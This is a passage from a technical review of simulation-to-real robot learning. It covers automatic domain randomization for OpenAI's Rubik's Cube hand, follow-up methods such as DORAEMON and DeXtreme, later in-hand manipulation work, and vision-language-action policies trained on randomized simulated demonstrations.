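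The success rates are rough because each policy had only ten trials. Two successful trials in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%. The 60% figure includes two trials that stopped at exactly 22 successes, the half-scramble mark. One trial missed that mark by one success, and another missed the full scramble by one. Every trial used the same scramble, so the test does not show how much the results vary between scrambles.

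ADR's contribution to the cube result is hard to isolate. In the comparison with equal training, the medians were 2 and 3, a difference that could be chance, and neither policy completed half a scramble. Success came only after months of training on 64 graphics cards and over 29,000 processor cores. The policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience, against about 100 for the 2018 block policy. During those months, the team also changed the simulator, ADR and the network design. The XL and XXL policies had almost the same entropy, so the width of the randomization ranges can't by itself explain why one did better.

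### Who decided what "solved" means

The network learned to turn the top face and to tip the cube so that another face came to the top, but not how to solve the puzzle. A standard program, Kociemba's algorithm, calculated the moves, and ordinary software passed them to the network one at a time as subgoals. The team divided the work this way because they were studying perception and dexterity, and computing a solution was already easy.

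In training, the program chose subgoals at random instead of taking them from solutions. When the faces were lined up, it chose either a quarter turn of the top face or a new orientation for the whole cube. The network received the target face angles and target orientation as inputs. The reward rules were the same as for the block.

Nothing in the inputs or the reward refers to a solved cube. In the trials in the table, the hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it. Akkaya and colleagues treat this as equivalent to solving, since reversing a sequence takes the same number of moves, and starting from a solved cube saved the staff from setting up a scramble for each trial. A human solver would find the two tasks quite different, because solving requires knowing the goal state.

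ADR therefore could not help teach the network which final arrangement the engineers wanted. The engineers specified the subgoals, the test for reaching each one and the thresholds for widening the ranges. When the policy turned the wrong face by accident, it usually turned that face back and then made the original move. It could do so because its inputs still included the target angles.

### Did the hand adapt?

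Akkaya and colleagues expected wide randomization to make a network with memory adapt. They argue that if the environments are varied enough, no single way of acting works in all of them, and a network of limited size can't store a separate solution for each. Training should then favour a network that identifies its environment during the episode. They call this emergent meta-learning, and define it as learning about the environment's physics, because each policy trained on only one task.

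The team tested this idea by running the Rubik's Cube policy in 10,000 simulated trials, each with a goal of 50 cube flips in a row. The first flip was the slowest, and the average time later settled at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less. The policy was also most likely to fail early in a trial. The team calculated times only from trials that reached all 50 flips, so that the average would not appear to improve just because difficult environments had dropped out.

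After the 10th and 30th flips, they interfered in one of three ways.

| Interference | What stayed the same | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the network's memory | the physics and the position of the cube and hand | the next flip was slower, with almost no extra failures |
| Draw new values for all randomized physics | the memory and the position of the cube and hand | the next flip was slower, with more failures |
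| Disable one random joint | the memory and the rest of the physics | failures jumped, then gradually declined |

Erasing the policy's memory comes close to the direct test for adaptation described in the first section, which neither the puck experiment nor the 2018 hand experiment included. The policy slowed down when it lost what it had learned earlier in the trial, even though the momentary situation and the physics stayed the same. Part of the slowdown could still have come from losing memory that helped the policy handle noisy measurements.

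In the trials with new physics, the policy failed more often with memories of the wrong environment than with no memories, which suggests that it acts on what it remembers about the physics. Akkaya and colleagues describe the policy as surprised by the change and performing actions that suited the old physics. But a sudden change can also directly make the hand drop the cube, for instance if the cube shrinks while the fingers are holding it.

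Policies that had a joint disabled partway through a trial improved again, but never did quite as well as policies that had the same kind of damage from the start. The team suggests that the first group's memory may have become less adjustable by then, or that this group had less time to learn about the damage. As expected, neither group did as well as policies with an undamaged hand.

The team also repeated the 2018 test, which used the policy's memory to predict whether a parameter was above or below its average. At the start of an episode, the predictions were no better than chance. After a few seconds, they were right more than 80% of the time for the size of the Rubik's Cube, but only 50 to 60% of the time for its mass.

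The difference makes some sense, because the policy flipped the cube slowly and deliberately, so its exact weight probably mattered little, while a slightly larger cube makes a face harder to turn. The block policy tossed its block around more and stored more information about mass. When the team divided the range of cube sizes into eight equal parts, about five seconds of handling reduced the uncertainty about size by 0.9 bits, roughly equivalent to ruling out half of the parts. The estimate did not improve after that.

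For block policies trained with ADR, the accuracy of the size predictions rose with entropy, from 68% for the small policy to 83% for the XL one. The wider-range policies had again trained for longer, so their better storage of size information could have come from either variety or practice. The interference trials are better evidence that the policy uses what it stores, and the two kinds of test together make a stronger case for adaptation than the earlier experiments did.

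### The glove, the blanket and the giraffe

The team also tested the real hand on the cube under disturbances that training had not included. They put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together with straps, covered it and the cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The hand still managed several flips and face turns in every case.

Akkaya and colleagues published videos of these trials but no success rates. They claim only that the hand could perform multiple flips and rotations, and their announcement adds that it did not perform at its best. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* went further, reporting that the hand had solved the cube with a glove on and with fingers tied together. The trials are encouraging evidence of tolerance, but they can't show whether the hand adapted to the glove or its usual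 movements happened to work with it.

Outside disturbance did not cause all the failures. As in 2018, the hand was more likely to drop the cube near the start of a trial. It was now also more likely to drop it after struggling with one face for a while. The team guesses that the policy had by then forgotten how the cube behaved, because a cube that hardly moves gives little information about its dynamics.

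### How other roboticists judged it

Alex Irpan, who had tried domain randomization himself, wrote on his blog that people were worrying too much about the solver, because it did not make the manipulation any easier. He still criticized OpenAI's video for not mentioning it. He was more disappointed to learn that the 60% success rate depended on sensors inside the cube. OpenAI's announcement gives the 60% and 20% figures without connecting them to the cube with sensors.

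Irpan's main objection was that simulator design still mattered a great deal. Akkaya and colleagues wrote that ADR "frees us from having an accurate model of the real world", but Irpan pointed out that performance jumped after the team improved the simulated finger joints. If a simulator of two magnets left out magnetism, he argued, no amount of variation in friction or mass would let a learner predict how they move. In his view, randomization replaces some of the engineers' time with computing time, at a rate that depends on the size of the simulator's unmodelled errors. He also thought it wasteful to ignore real data during training, since even a small amount can help a learner.

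The published algorithm narrows a range when performance at its edge is poor, so Irpan was mistaken in writing that the ranges never narrow.

The roboticists whom MIT Technology Review interviewed admired the result but doubted the larger claims. Marcin Andrychowicz of OpenAI said he expected the approach to work for other objects and lead to widespread adoption of robots. Dmitry Berenson of the University of Michigan said the block and the cube were isolated tasks, with "a huge amount of engineering" behind each one. He argued that a real kitchen or cleaning job varies in more ways than anyone can reasonably simulate. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT objected that people who learn a new kitchen skill don't relearn how to move their arms, whereas a network trained from scratch has to. She had some connection to the work, since OpenAI thanked her for comments on a draft.

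The experiments in the tables support Berenson's point about the amount of engineering involved. The same method carried over from the block to the cube, but with a new simulator model, a rebuilt cube, months of training and several changes along the way.

### The end of the programme

OpenAI stopped its robotics research, including its work on ADR, in October 2020, about a year after the Rubik's Cube paper. The team never published a system that solved an ordinary cube reliably. The company told VentureBeat that other approaches, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, were producing faster progress (*OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*). The decision became public in July 2021, when co-founder Wojciech Zaremba mentioned it in a podcast (Oitzman, 2021, *OpenAI abandons robotics research*).

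Wodecki (2024), in *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown*, found job advertisements for a new robotics team that would train models to handle several kinds of data, including language, for partner companies' robots. This differs from training one hand for one task in simulation.

### Widening without testing the edges

Other researchers kept the idea of widening ranges automatically and looked for cheaper ways to do it. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, criticize ADR for spending half of its episodes with a parameter at the edge of its range. They add that each group of test results can change only one edge, and that ADR throws the results away when they meet neither threshold. Their own method, DORAEMON, states the aim directly as an optimization problem:

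maximize the entropy of P, subject to: probability of success under P ≥ α

P is again the distribution from which the simulator draws the parameters. The method makes the training environments as varied as possible while the policy still succeeds in at least a fraction α of them. The team used α = 0.5. A limit on each update also keeps the new distribution close to the old one.

DORAEMON reuses the ordinary training episodes to estimate whether a wider distribution would still satisfy the condition. If a proposed distribution makes heavy boxes twice as common, each success with a heavy box counts double in the estimate. If the success rate drops too low, the method searches for a nearby distribution with a higher one. Since every episode gives information about all parameters, the distribution can widen in many directions at once.

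The paper includes a small example in which some environments are impossible. A cart has to balance on a slope whose angle varies, and beyond a certain angle its motor is too weak. The training distribution spread well into the impossible angles with a low α and stopped earlier with a high α, but in both cases the policy learned to balance on every slope the motor could manage.

Tiboni and colleagues compared methods on six simulated tasks and then on a real arm that had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. They did not give the policy the position of the box's centre of mass, and they randomized 17 quantities. LSDR, the other automatic method in the table, comes from *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* and widens its ranges towards a reference range that engineers supply.

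| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm (30 attempts) | Average final distance on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15% | 13% | 8.1 cm |
| Widest ranges from the start | 0% | 0% | 23.3 cm |
| LSDR | 38% | 47% | 7.4 cm |
| ADR | 30% | 27% | 4.2 cm |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% | 2.7 cm |

DORAEMON also outperformed ADR on all six simulated tasks. The difference between 60% and 47% on the real arm could be due to chance, but the gap to ADR is less likely to be. ADR's success rate was low partly because of the 3 cm limit, since its boxes ended up only 4.2 cm from the target on average, closer than LSDR's.

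The team ran its own version of ADR with far less computing power than OpenAI used, and attributes ADR's poor result to how slowly its ranges grew. The comparison is therefore useful for judging training with modest computing power, but gives little evidence about whether DORAEMON would have done better than ADR with 13,000 years of experience. The widest fixed ranges taught the policy nothing useful, which agrees with OpenAI's finding that gradual widening helps.

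Engineers using DORAEMON no longer have to choose a range for each parameter, but they have to write a rule for which attempts count as successes. For the box, the rule used the distance to the target. The method widens the training distribution according to that rule, so it would widen it just as readily for a policy that satisfied a badly written one.

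## In-hand manipulation since 2022

In October 2022, two years after OpenAI stopped its robotics research, *DeXtreme* (Handa, Allshire and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2022) presented a version of the block task that needs much less equipment. It used an Allegro Hand, which has four fingers and 16 motor-driven joints and costs about a tenth as much as OpenAI's Shadow Hand. The hand's only built-in sensors measure joint angles, and the team fixed its wrist in place. Three ordinary colour cameras located the block, without motion capture or a cage to control the light.

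### How DeXtreme trained

The rules followed OpenAI's, including the tolerance of 0.4 radians and the 80-second limit. But a target could be any orientation, while OpenAI had used only targets with a flat face on top, and trials did not stop at 50 successes, as OpenAI's did.

Each graphics card simulated 16,384 hands at once, and eight cards trained the best policy in 60 hours. OpenAI's 2019 block policy, trained with a comparable algorithm, had taken almost two weeks on a far larger cluster.

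The team set most ranges by automatic domain randomization, as in the Rubik's Cube project. Each of the eight GPUs kept its own set of ranges, so that training would cover more combinations of extreme values. The table shows some of the ranges, with friction, motor torque and mass given as multiples of their standard values.

| Quantity | Starting range | Range after training |
|---|---|---|
| Friction of the cube | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.01 to 1.60 |
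| Friction of the hand | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.54 to 1.58 |
| Motor torque | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 2.49 |
| Chance that a command arrives a step late | up to 5% | up to 31% |
| Steps between updates of the cube's position | 1 | 1 to 6 |
| Mass of the cube | 0.4 to 1.6 | the same |

The mass stayed in a fixed range because the simulator could not change it during a run.

Fingers often hid the cube from the cameras, which made the estimated position jump. To prepare the policy for this, the simulator replaced readings of the cube's position and orientation with random values in up to 30% of steps. A policy with memory can learn to ignore these readings because they don't fit earlier ones.

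The vision network learned from 5 million rendered pictures with random materials, camera positions and image noise. It marked the cube's eight corners in each picture, and a geometric calculation gave the cube's position and orientation from those marks. The team put letters on the coloured faces because colour alone proved unreliable. Under changing light, yellow could look white in the camera images. The training set contained no real pictures, but when the estimates in real trials were poor for some arrangement of hand and cube, the team rendered more pictures of that arrangement.

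### What wider ranges changed on the robot

Handa and colleagues compared this policy with one trained on hand-tuned ranges. They ran ten trials of each policy on each of three days and counted the targets reached in a row.

| Training | Average on each day | Median on each day | Best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ranges | 27.8, 26.6, 20.8 | 14, 20.5, 12 | 112 |
| Hand-tuned ranges | 14.8, 11.9, 10.0 | 14.5, 9.5, 9.5 | 35 |

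Over 30 trials each, the policy with automatic ranges averaged about 25 targets and the one with hand-tuned ranges about 12. The difference comes almost entirely from the long trials, where eight trials with automatic ranges beat the best hand-tuned trial. Early failures were about equally common, with 9 automatic trials and 10 hand-tuned ones ending at seven targets or fewer. In a random pair of trials, one from each policy, the policy with automatic ranges does better only about 63% of the time, compared with 88% in OpenAI's equal-training comparison. With 30 trials each, luck could still explain a difference of that size.

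The team found that policies trained with the same ranges but different random seeds performed quite differently on the robot. They suspect that many policies do equally well in simulation and differ only on the real robot. The table compares a single policy of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of the ranges from that of the seed. The policy with automatic ranges also trained for almost twice as long.

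The two methods performed similarly in simulation, where the hand-tuned policy averaged about 35 successes and the other about 38, though the test conditions may have differed. On the robot, the hand-tuned policy lost about two thirds of its score and the other lost about one third.

The best DeXtreme policy outperformed OpenAI's 2018 camera-based policy, which averaged 15.2 consecutive successes, but did worse than OpenAI's most heavily trained 2019 policy, which averaged 32 with motion capture. The hands, cubes and sensors all differed, so neither comparison is strong evidence about the method.

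### What went wrong

Policies trained with hand-tuned randomization ranges sometimes left the cube stuck in one position until time ran out. Policies trained with automatic ranges usually got it moving again, which the team attributes to more varied training. However, the policies with automatic ranges also tended to wrap their fingers around the cube, which hid the letters from all three cameras.

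Much of the trouble was mechanical. Fast movements burned the flat cables between the finger joints, and in one trial smoke came out of the hand. After 10 to 15 trials, the team had to rest the hand for a few hours, tighten screws and replace cables. Tape left on the palm from another project added so much friction that the cube no longer slid, and the fingers pushed harder to free it. The team removed the tape instead of training the policy to handle it.

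When the team replayed real positions in the simulator, small errors in the camera estimates sometimes made the cube and fingers overlap. The team therefore also could not fit the cube's friction or mass to real movements, so randomization had to cover those values.

### Other objects and a correction from real data

DeXtreme handled one cube. Most later projects handle many objects but have the easier goal of keeping an object spinning around a given axis instead of bringing it to an exact orientation.

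In-hand manipulation does not strictly require touch sensors or cameras. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes HORA, a policy that trained only on simulated cylinders and then rotated dozens of real objects using joint readings alone. Joint readings carry some information about force, because a finger that stops short of its commanded angle is probably pressing against something. A series of readings can indicate how heavy or wide the object is. The survey also describes a pen-spinning policy that trained in simulation and then trained further on fewer than 50 recorded real movements, after which it could spin more than ten pen-like objects.

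Liu, Wang and Yi (2025), in *DexNDM*, also used only joint readings, plus the wrist's direction and the axis of rotation. They trained five specialist policies on different kinds of object with randomized physical properties, then trained one network to imitate the successful attempts of all five. This network ran on a LEAP Hand, another research robot hand.

The team learned how the real joints respond under load instead of widening the randomization ranges. Recording real rotations would have been slow, because someone has to pick up the object after every drop. So the team put the hand in a box of soft balls and replayed movements from simulation. The balls put constantly changing loads on the fingers, and nobody had to reset anything.

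From these recordings, one small model per joint learned to predict the joint's next angle from its own recent angles and commands. A second network then learned a correction c to each command a, so that

predicted next angle on the real hand, given a + c ≈ next angle in the simulator

The correction runs on the robot and makes the real joints move more like the simulated ones. Gao's correction for humanoid robots instead made the simulator behave like the robot.

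The table gives the average angle, in radians, that the hand turned objects around the vertical axis with its palm facing down. A full turn is about 6.3 radians.

| Objects | No correction | One model for the whole hand | One model per joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular shapes | 11.7 | 7.4 | 23.8 |
| Small objects | 6.9 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Irregular shapes, such as animals | 5.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 |

The correction doubled the rotation for regular shapes. The gains around the other axes were often smaller, for example from 9.8 to 11.4 radians around one horizontal axis.

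A correction built on a model of the whole hand did worse than no correction. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training data. The combined movements of all the joints in the ball box differ from those around a real object, but the movements of any single joint are similar in both, so a model that ignores the other joints still works when the hand holds something. The team also adapted Gao's method, but the resulting policy could not rotate even a simple cylinder. They trained that correction on a hand moving freely in the air, so the failure reflects the data more than the method.

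### Measuring the joints and adding touch

In *WM-Craftnet*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined randomization with joint calibration, touch sensors and a wrist-mounted depth camera on a five-fingered Sharpa Wave hand with 22 joints. Before training, they moved the real joints back and forth once a second and adjusted the simulated joints until the size and delay of their swings matched. They randomized physics, sensor readings and starting positions to cover the remaining differences between the simulated and real hands.

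They also trained a recurrent network, which they call a world model, to reconstruct the sensor readings from noisy inputs and to predict the reward. For example, it learned to turn a noisy depth image into a clean one, which was possible because the simulator provides the clean version. The policy received a 16-number summary of this network's memory along with the sensor readings.

The physical hand made ten attempts to rotate each of 20 objects, 11 of which had not appeared in training. An attempt succeeded if the hand rotated the object more than half a turn.

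| Policy | Successes in 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| Joint readings only | 41 |
| Joint readings and touch | 33 |
| Joint readings and depth camera | 45 |
| Joint readings, touch and depth camera | 53 |
| World model with all three | 175 |

All five policies trained with the same reward and randomization ranges, so the ranges can't explain why the last one did so much better. The first four performed similarly, and adding touch made no clear difference among them.

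The source of the large gain is less clear. In simulation, the world model scored 414 when trained from scratch, barely above the best ordinary policy at 387, and 753 when the team had first trained its prediction network on the same nine objects. Much of its advantage in simulation came from this extra training, which the simpler policies did not get. Yin and most of the team work for the company that makes the hand, and they built the competing policies themselves. Half a turn is also a low standard. When the team disturbed the object severely in simulation, the best policy recovered in only 14% of trials.

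Other projects measure forces as well as positions. One system in the survey calculates each motor's torque from its electric current, which allowed a policy trained in simulation to control its grip force on a real hand. The policy in *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) received joint torques and five contact forces, but not the cube's orientation. Its task was to turn a cube in 90-degree steps around only one axis, because the hand has too few joints for more.

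### Contact physics that resists randomization

These systems still depend on a simulator's model of contact between finger and object. Some of the errors in that model come from wrong parameter values, and others from missing physical mechanisms.

The clearest missing mechanism is the contact patch. In the simplest contact model, a fingertip touches an object at a single point, and friction can resist a sideways force of up to μN, where N is the pressing force and μ the friction coefficient. A single point can't resist twisting, but a real fingertip flattens into a small patch that can. For a round patch of radius r with even pressure, the largest twisting force it resists is

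T = ⅔ μ N r

As an invented example, suppose two fingertips pinch an 80-gram block 1 cm to the side of its centre of mass. Gravity twists the block with about 7.8 millinewton-metres (mNm) of torque. If each finger presses with 2 N, the friction coefficient μ is 0.8 and each contact patch has a radius of 5 mm, the two patches can resist about 10.7 mNm, so the block stays level. Point contacts can't resist this twist, so with them the block swings down. A policy trained on point contacts would never learn that this grip works, however widely the engineers varied μ.

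MuJoCo, the simulator that OpenAI used, has a separate coefficient for twisting friction, so engineers can roughly approximate the contact patch by randomizing that coefficient over a range. But the patch grows as the finger presses harder. Under a standard model of elastic contact, halving the pressing force cuts the twisting resistance to about 40% of its original value, rather than the 50% that a fixed coefficient gives. Capturing this effect requires a better contact model.

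Randomizing contact stiffness and damping can imitate how a soft rubber fingertip compresses and springs back, but not how it wraps around the edge of a block, because wrapping changes where the forces act. Simulating the wrapping requires a deformable fingertip model, which takes much more computing time.

DeXtreme varied the cube's friction by a factor of 160, but a single friction value for a whole episode makes the object uniformly slippery. Real friction differs between a clean fingertip and a dusty one, and it usually drops once sliding begins. Engineers can add parameters for these effects, but a simulator with point contacts cannot reproduce the early warning of a slip, when the rim of the contact patch starts to slide before the centre does. A point contact either holds or slides, so the simulator needs a patch model before a policy can learn to use this warning.

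A randomization range can cover motor wear well if the wear makes the motors steadily weaker or slower. The thumb of the DeXtreme hand had a loose wire during most of the experiments, and the team was surprised at how well the policies did anyway. A constant value can't represent an intermittent fault like that, and the range for motor torque never went below 0.9 times the standard value. Measurements of the hand also go out of date as it wears, but a procedure like Liu's ball box would make it practical to repeat them because it needs no supervision.

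How a simulated object rolls depends on both its physical parameters and its shape. Rolling resistance is a single coefficient, which OpenAI left fixed in 2018. Simulators also often build curved objects from flat pieces, so a simulated ball can rock from one facet to the next, and only modeling the shape more finely fixes this.

Simulators also differ in how they model contact. Liu and colleagues tested their policy in two simulators other than the one it trained in. In each, a learned correction raised the rotation score by about half, though scores varied a lot between runs. In *Neural Robot Dynamics*, Xu and colleagues go further and replace the simulator's contact computation with a network that engineers can fine-tune on real recordings.

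### Is touch the missing ingredient?

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, argued that current methods will not produce dexterous humanoid robots. He mainly criticized companies such as Figure and Tesla, which plan to train robots on videos of people working, but his argument about touch also applies to hands trained in simulation.

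Brooks argues that learning from raw data worked for speech, images and text partly because engineers had already found good ways to record and process those signals for people, which they have not done for touch. Human hands have about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip, and some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. In a video he describes, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds, but with her fingertips numbed she fumbles and takes four times as long. Brooks concludes that a robot trained without touch data is learning from the wrong data, and he expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang had called the gap a "few-years-away problem", Scientific American reports. Both men have a business interest in the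 question, and Brooks's company makes warehouse robots on wheels.

Brooks also objects that reinforcement learning produces a rule mapping the current sensor readings to the next action, while people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. This description fits policies with memory less well, because they also use earlier readings, but even those policies do not plan a sequence of subtasks.

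The best counterevidence appeared within weeks of the essay. Liu's hand had no touch sensors, yet it turned a cube by 39 radians, compared with 6.5 reported for AnyRotate, an earlier system with detailed touch sensing. It also turned three other objects further than AnyRotate did. The comparison is rough because the AnyRotate figures come from another laboratory and another hand, but it shows that a robot can rotate many objects in the air without touch. The numbed woman also lit her match in the end, so her experiment shows that touch makes a person much faster, not that the task is impossible without it.

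Yin's results seem to support this. When the team switched off the trained policy's touch signals in simulation, its score fell by only 4%. But those signals were simulated and recorded only whether each sensor was in contact, so the test provides little evidence about the rich sense of touch that Brooks has in mind.

Simulated touch that includes forces seems to help more. In *The Role of Touch*, Almeida, Laschi and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated Shadow Hand force and torque readings at its five fingertips. The hand learned about three times faster, and its streaks of successes grew by up to 26%. The benefit was larger when the hand had fewer or noisier readings from other sensors. For a golf-ball-sized sphere, the best arrangement they tried put all five sensors in the palm. They did not test this on a real robot, where the simulated forces would also have to match the real ones.

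The reply to Brooks is limited mainly by the tasks these hands performed. Turning an object in the hand requires far less information about small forces than buttoning a shirt or picking up a single match, and none of the hands attempted tasks like the last two unaided. Liu's team used its rotation policy in a remotely operated system for assembling parts and using tools, but a person supplied the plan. The team names the lack of richer sensing as the main limitation of its method and suggests adding touch.

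## Robot policies that act from camera images and instructions

A vision-language-action model is a network meant to learn many skills, whereas each robot hand in the last section learned one. It takes in a camera picture and a written instruction, such as "place the empty cup on the coaster", and outputs robot movements. Engineers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it further on demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing each task. Real demonstrations are slow to collect because a person has to steer the robot. In a simulator, a program can compute the movements from the positions of the objects, and some systems, such as *MolmoB0T* (2026), learn their robot skills only from simulated data.

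Training by imitation changes the objective from the first section. For a picture o, an instruction l and the demonstrated actions a, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

L(π) = E<sub>λ∼P</sub> [ E<sub>(o, l, a)</sub> [ | π(o, l) − a | ] ]

The outer average over λ is the same as before, but there is no reward. The demonstrated actions determine what the network learns to do, and the instruction is an input that names the task.

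### Five factors, one at a time

Most projects randomize everything at once, so nobody can tell which variation helped. Jin, Zhu and colleagues separated the factors in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, a study from March 2026 with more than 10,000 real trials. They trained an open model called OpenVLA-OFT on 100 simulated demonstrations per task, then ran it zero-shot on a two-armed robot with one camera. The five tasks were pressing a bell, placing a cup on a coaster, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls and picking up two bottles. For each training episode, the simulator could vary:

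- the background, with wall and table textures from a library of 11,000
- the colour, brightness and position of the lights
- distractors on the table, from a set of 731 objects
- the height of the table, by up to 3 cm either way
- the position of the camera, by up to 1 cm

On the real robot, the team began with a white background, constant lighting, the objects from training and an otherwise empty table. They then changed one thing at a time, using three other table surfaces, three coloured lights, unfamiliar objects of the same kind, or 2, 4 or 8 distractors. They also moved the objects around a 3 × 3 grid. Each policy had 260 trials per task, and 520 for the cup. The results table gives success rates over all these conditions, and its last column averages the five tasks.

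| Varied in training | Bell | Cup | Hammer | Bowls | Bottles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 26.2 | 1.5 | 7 |
| Distractors | 3.1 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 27.3 | 4.6 | 8 |
| Lighting | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 31.5 | 7.3 | 13 |
| Background | 11.5 | 10.2 | 2.7 | 40.4 | 12.3 | 15 |
| Camera position | 23.5 | 17.5 | 4.6 | 42.3 | 16.2 | 21 |
| Table height | 36.9 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 49.6 | 15.4 | 27 |
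| Height, camera, distractors | 40.0 | 26.3 | 6.5 | 52.7 | 16.5 | 28 |
| Height, camera, lighting | 44.2 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 54.6 | 20.0 | 31 |
| Height, camera, background | 47.7 | 33.5 | 8.5 | 60.0 | 21.2 | 34 |
| All five | 49.7 | 41.0 | 11.5 | 63.1 | 23.8 | 38 |

Varying the two spatial factors, table height and camera position, helped more than varying the three appearance factors. Each spatial factor beat random backgrounds in all five tasks, but camera position led by only 2 points in the bowl task, where chance could shift a result by about 6. The ranking also depends on how widely each factor was varied. Varying table height by only a millimetre, for example, would presumably have helped little.

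Varying distractors alone had almost no effect, although it had been the most important variation for Tobin's block detectors. The policy trained without any variation succeeded in only 14 of 120 trials even on an uncluttered table, so it had more basic problems than clutter. Clutter mattered more once those problems were reduced. The policy trained with all five factors succeeded in 51% of trials in the plain set-up and 25% with distractors present.

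### Why camera position differs from texture

When the tablecloth changes, the cup stays at the same place in the picture and the right movement stays the same, so the network can learn to disregard the cloth. When the camera moves, the right movement again stays the same, but the cup appears somewhere else in the picture. The network can't disregard where the cup appears, because it needs that to find the cup. If q is the cup's position relative to the camera, its position relative to the robot is

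p = R q + t

where R is the camera's orientation and t its location. The arm has to reach p, but the picture gives information about q. Suppose, as an invented example, that the cup is 80 cm away and the camera turns by 2 degrees. A network that still assumes the old direction will reach about 3 cm to one side of the cup.

Jin's policy did not receive R and t, so it had to infer them from cues in the image, such as the robot's own arms. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (2025) notes that policies can also estimate the camera's pose from the table and the floor. It tests policies in scenes that remove those cues by varying the robot's position on the table and the table's position on the floor, and it proposes giving the policy the camera's pose as an input.

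Varying the table height also changes how high the gripper must stop. Tobin's detectors could use a fixed table height to estimate distance from a single image, but Jin's policy had to infer the height.

Jin and colleagues did not deliberately move the real camera or table during these tests. Randomizing their positions in simulation may have helped by making the policy tolerate small set-up errors, since a real camera is never exactly where the simulator puts it. Jin and colleagues suggest instead that spatial variation strengthens the link between the network's visual input and the robot's movements. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

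Other work confirms that moving the camera seriously hurts performance. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests these models in simulation while changing one factor at a time, and *AnyCamVLA* (2026) reports that success fell from over 90% to below 30% under the *LIBERO-Plus* camera changes. In *ViewPACT*, Tu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a network to output both its actions and the positions of the gripper and objects relative to the camera. It succeeded in 68% of trials over four real tasks, compared with 3% for ordinary imitation from a fixed viewpoint and 31% for the best alternative they tried. Training used some real pictures, so the transfer was not zero-shot, but the result suggests that the missing ability was locating the gripper and objects.

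### New variation at every frame

In the experiments above, the simulator randomized each factor once per episode. Jin and colleagues also tried randomizing the camera position, background or lighting at every step. On the real robot, this raised the success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points for the camera, 2 to 13 for the background and 0 to 2 for the lighting, depending on the task.

The team's explanation is that the policy can no longer overfit to a scene that stays the same throughout an episode. Drawing a new background for every frame also adds variety. A bell demonstration lasts about 85 steps, so 100 demonstrations contain about 8,500 backgrounds, compared with 100 if the simulator draws one per episode.

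Muratore's warning about cubes that change size mid-episode doesn't apply here, because textures, lights and cameras don't affect the physics. Jin and colleagues held the table height and distractors fixed within each episode to keep the task feasible. The policy also acts only on the current image. A policy with memory might use several frames to locate the camera, which would be impossible if the camera jumped at every step.

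### Rendering, physics and practice

The same team trained policies with all five factors varied but with simpler rendering. Real-world success averaged 38% across the tasks with the most realistic images, 30% with a medium setting and 15% with the crudest. They conclude that realism adds little beyond the medium setting. This holds for the bell, where success rose only from 46% to 50% between the medium and most realistic settings, but for the cup it rose from 23% to 41%.

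Unrealistic physics reduced success less than the crudest images did. The team cut the simulator's gravity from 9.81 to 0.05 m/s² and friction from 0.5 to 0.001, and the policy still succeeded in about 30% of real trials. OpenAI's hand lost most of its ability with much smaller physics errors, probably because Jin's arms move to commanded joint angles and mostly hold things firmly, so their movements depend little on an object's weight.

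Reinforcement learning, or practice by trial and error, also helped, even without randomization. A version of the model trained only on unrandomized demonstrations succeeded in 5.6% of real trials. Further reinforcement learning in the same unrandomized simulator raised this to 33.4%, and adding randomization during that stage raised it to 42.8%.

### SimVLA: six categories at once

In *SimVLA*, Baik and Lee (2026) attempted longer tasks, in which a two-armed robot on wheels had to find an object in a kitchen, pick it up and take it somewhere. Their program generated about 200,000 simulated demonstrations of 35 tasks. They randomized the camera, the kitchen, the lighting, the robot's dynamics, and the objects' physical properties and appearance all at once. The camera's rotation varied by up to 5 degrees, and its position typically by about 3 cm. They had first measured the robot, which reduced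 the average mismatch between the real and simulated hand positions from 83 to 13 mm.

The comparison policy is π<sub>0.5</sub>, a strong pretrained model that was trained further on 200 real demonstrations per task from a mock kitchen. The table counts complete successes.

| Real setting | SimVLA, no real demonstrations | π<sub>0.5</sub> with real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, as in the demonstrations | 38 of 100 | 58 of 100 |
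| Objects and furniture moved | 41 of 100 | 26 of 100 |
| Background and lighting changed | 35 of 100 | 37 of 100 |
| A pantry | 26 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| A real home | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

SimVLA did about equally well everywhere, while the policy trained with real demonstrations did better in the kitchen where the team had recorded them and was nearly useless in other rooms. Rearranging the furniture hurt that policy more than changing the furniture's appearance, which fits Jin's results. However, Baik and Lee suspect that image augmentation during training made the policy less sensitive to changes in appearance.

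SimVLA still failed in most trials. It was weakest at putting a bowl in a drawer, which it completed in 16 of 60 attempts in the mock kitchen. The robot had to grasp the bowl, pull the handle, place the bowl and close the drawer, and a mistake at any stage ruined the attempt.

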